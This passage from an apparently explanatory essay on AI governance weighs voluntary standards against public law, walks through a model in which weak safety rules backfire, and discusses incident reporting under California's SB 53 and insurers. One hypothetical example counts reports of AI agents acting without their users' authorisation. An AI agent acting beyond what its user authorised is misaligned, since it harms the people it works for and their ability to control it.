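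These risks are greatest if private bodies replace public ones. The FRONTIER Act would instead give officials information about dangerous models and the power to stop their use. Leicht also accepts that private governance can be useful as long as governments build their own expertise at the same time. Hadfield and Freedman, who support private governance, argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, published by Fathom, that it can do things government can't but cannot replace government.

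There is better evidence on whether voluntary action reduces the demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials reacted to companies' voluntary programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter environmental regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

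This result is worrying for AI because a handful of frontier developers could all join a programme much more easily than thousands of factories could. A certificate that every leading developer held might reassure officials even if it covered only everyday faults. But these were experiments on attitudes to environmental problems, and whether a legislature passes a law also depends on lobbying, elections and recent accidents.

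In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies of how people responded when companies announced voluntary changes, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens. The announcements could increase, rather than reduce, public support for a law requiring the same practice, perhaps because they made people see the issue as one that needed regulation. The effect differed with people's political views.

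Both sets of findings may be right, because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than what companies were already doing, while Dana and Nadler asked about rules that would make companies' existing practice compulsory. If so, a certificate for AI agents could make it easier to pass a law requiring such certificates, and harder to pass a law on models that developers use only in-house, which the certificate doesn't cover.

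Voluntary action can cause harm even if it only delays a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of activism, boycotts and regulation, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Suppose a voluntary standard would prevent $100 million of harm a year, starting now, while a law would prevent $300 million a year. Without the standard, the legislature would pass the law in two years. The standard prevents $200 million of harm in those two years, but each year that it delays the law allows an extra $200 million of harm. If the delay is longer than a year, the standard does more harm than good.

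If no law was likely for ten years, the same standard would be worth having even if it caused a delay of more than four years. Mueller and Yoo (2026) make a similar case in *Taking Standards Seriously* for voluntary standards that companies and other interested groups develop openly together. They call these the most promising "second-best" approach when practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach. Much of their disagreement with Leicht is about what governments would otherwise do. Someone who expects Congress to act soon should worry more about displacement than someone who expects it to do nothing.

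### A weak rule can displace private effort

Public rules can reduce private effort too. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The developer first invests in the model's safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and decides how much more to invest, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.

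The table is based on one of their examples, with rounder numbers. Each unit of safety adds $16 million in revenue, which the companies split equally. A company that adds *x* units of safety pays *x*² million dollars, so each additional unit costs more than the one before.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
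|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | $48m | $48m |
| 7 for the finished product | 0 | 7 | 7 | $56m | $7m |
| 8 for the developer's model, 16 for the finished product | 8 | 8 | 16 | $64m | $64m |

In this example, any minimum between 6 and 8 units for the finished product makes it less safe. Without a rule, the companies reach 8 units. If the minimum is 7, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 7 units whatever the developer does, so the developer can stop spending on safety and still collect half the revenue. The specialist then does only the minimum, because an eighth unit would cost it $15 million and bring it $8 million.

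The last row shows how a stronger rule can benefit everyone in the model. Both companies would earn more if each added 8 units, but without a rule, the specialist would gain by adding only 4, and the developer knows this. A rule that binds both companies prevents the specialist from adding less. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules for the specialist can backfire across a wide range of cases in which the companies would otherwise invest in both safety and performance. Rules that apply only to the developer don't backfire in their model.

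A private certificate could have the same effect as a weak law. If business buyers insisted that every AI agent pass an easy test, a developer could leave its customers to do whatever the test required. The model probably overstates how well customers could make up for the developer's missing work, because it treats a unit of safety from the specialist as a perfect replacement for one from the developer. A hospital supplier can block some bad answers, but it may be unable to find or remove a rare fault in the underlying model. That makes it more dangerous for a developer to leave safety work to its customers, but it also gives buyers a reason to prefer a developer that doesn't. The model leaves out this competition between developers because it mostly considers one developer and one specialist. It also counts only the companies' revenue, not harm to other people.

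### Reports that help insurers

Public rules can also make private incentives work better. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which put more emphasis on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff think California was wise to focus on reporting, because insurers and governments could use the data to measure risks and learn which safeguards work.

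Information about the safeguards that safe companies use is as important to an insurer as information about accidents. Suppose companies report 30 incidents in which an AI agent did something its user hadn't authorised, and 24 of those agents had no limit on the size of their transactions. If 80% of all agents lacked such limits, agents with limits had incidents at the same rate as agents without them, so the reports are not evidence that limits prevent incidents.

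Reports are less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophes, because catastrophes are so rare. If five developers went ten years without one, an insurer could be 95% confident only that each developer's yearly risk had been below about 6%. The expected annual loss on a $2 billion policy could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $120 million. Data on near misses could narrow that range, provided the law required developers to report them and the state let insurers see enough detail.

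Insurance can also give a developer a reason to hide near misses. If reporting one would raise its premium by $4 million, and the state could fine it at most $1 million for concealment, the developer would save at least $3 million by staying silent, even if it was certain to be caught. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The limit does not apply to damages that victims might win in court, but it may be too low to keep developers reporting honestly once insurers use their reports to set premiums. An insurer could help by refusing to pay claims from a developer that had concealed an earlier incident.

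### Threats of regulation and standards that become law

Companies may adopt a private standard because they fear a stricter law. Suppose a proposed law would cost each of five developers $100 million a year and has a 50% chance of passing. If all five adopt a voluntary standard that costs each $20 million a year, the chance falls to 20%. The standard is worth adopting because it reduces each developer's expected cost from the law by $30 million a year, which is $10 million more than the standard costs.

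The arrangement lasts only as long as the threat of legislation does. If an election cuts the chance of the law passing to 15%, the standard can save a developer at most $15 million, and all five would rather drop it. Legislators could maintain the threat by passing a law that takes effect automatically if companies abandon the standard or miss its targets. Companies would then have a reason to keep their promise as well as make it, but the government would still need someone to check whether they had kept it.

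A private standard can also become the law. Insurers helped to write the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and American states and cities later made the code part of their building rules. Companies that already meet a standard have less reason to oppose such a law, and may support one that raises their competitors' costs. Insurers may support it too. Trout lists lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers reduce losses, and car insurers, for example, campaigned for compulsory airbags.

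Making a standard compulsory matters most if the companies that refuse it are the most dangerous. Suppose eight careful developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and two careless ones each have a 5% chance. A standard halves the risk for any developer that follows it. If only the careful ones adopt it, the expected number of disasters falls from 18 a century to 14. If the law then requires the other two to follow it, the number falls to 9, a drop of 5 compared with 4 from voluntary adoption.

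If a legislature adopts a standard too early, the standard may be hard to replace if it proves ineffective. Private use lets legislators see first whether a standard works, especially if some companies adopt it before others and someone outside the industry measures the results. For everyday faults, a year or two of records might be enough. A standard for rare disasters could go decades without a clear result, so legislators would have to judge it by whether it stopped deliberate attacks and near misses.
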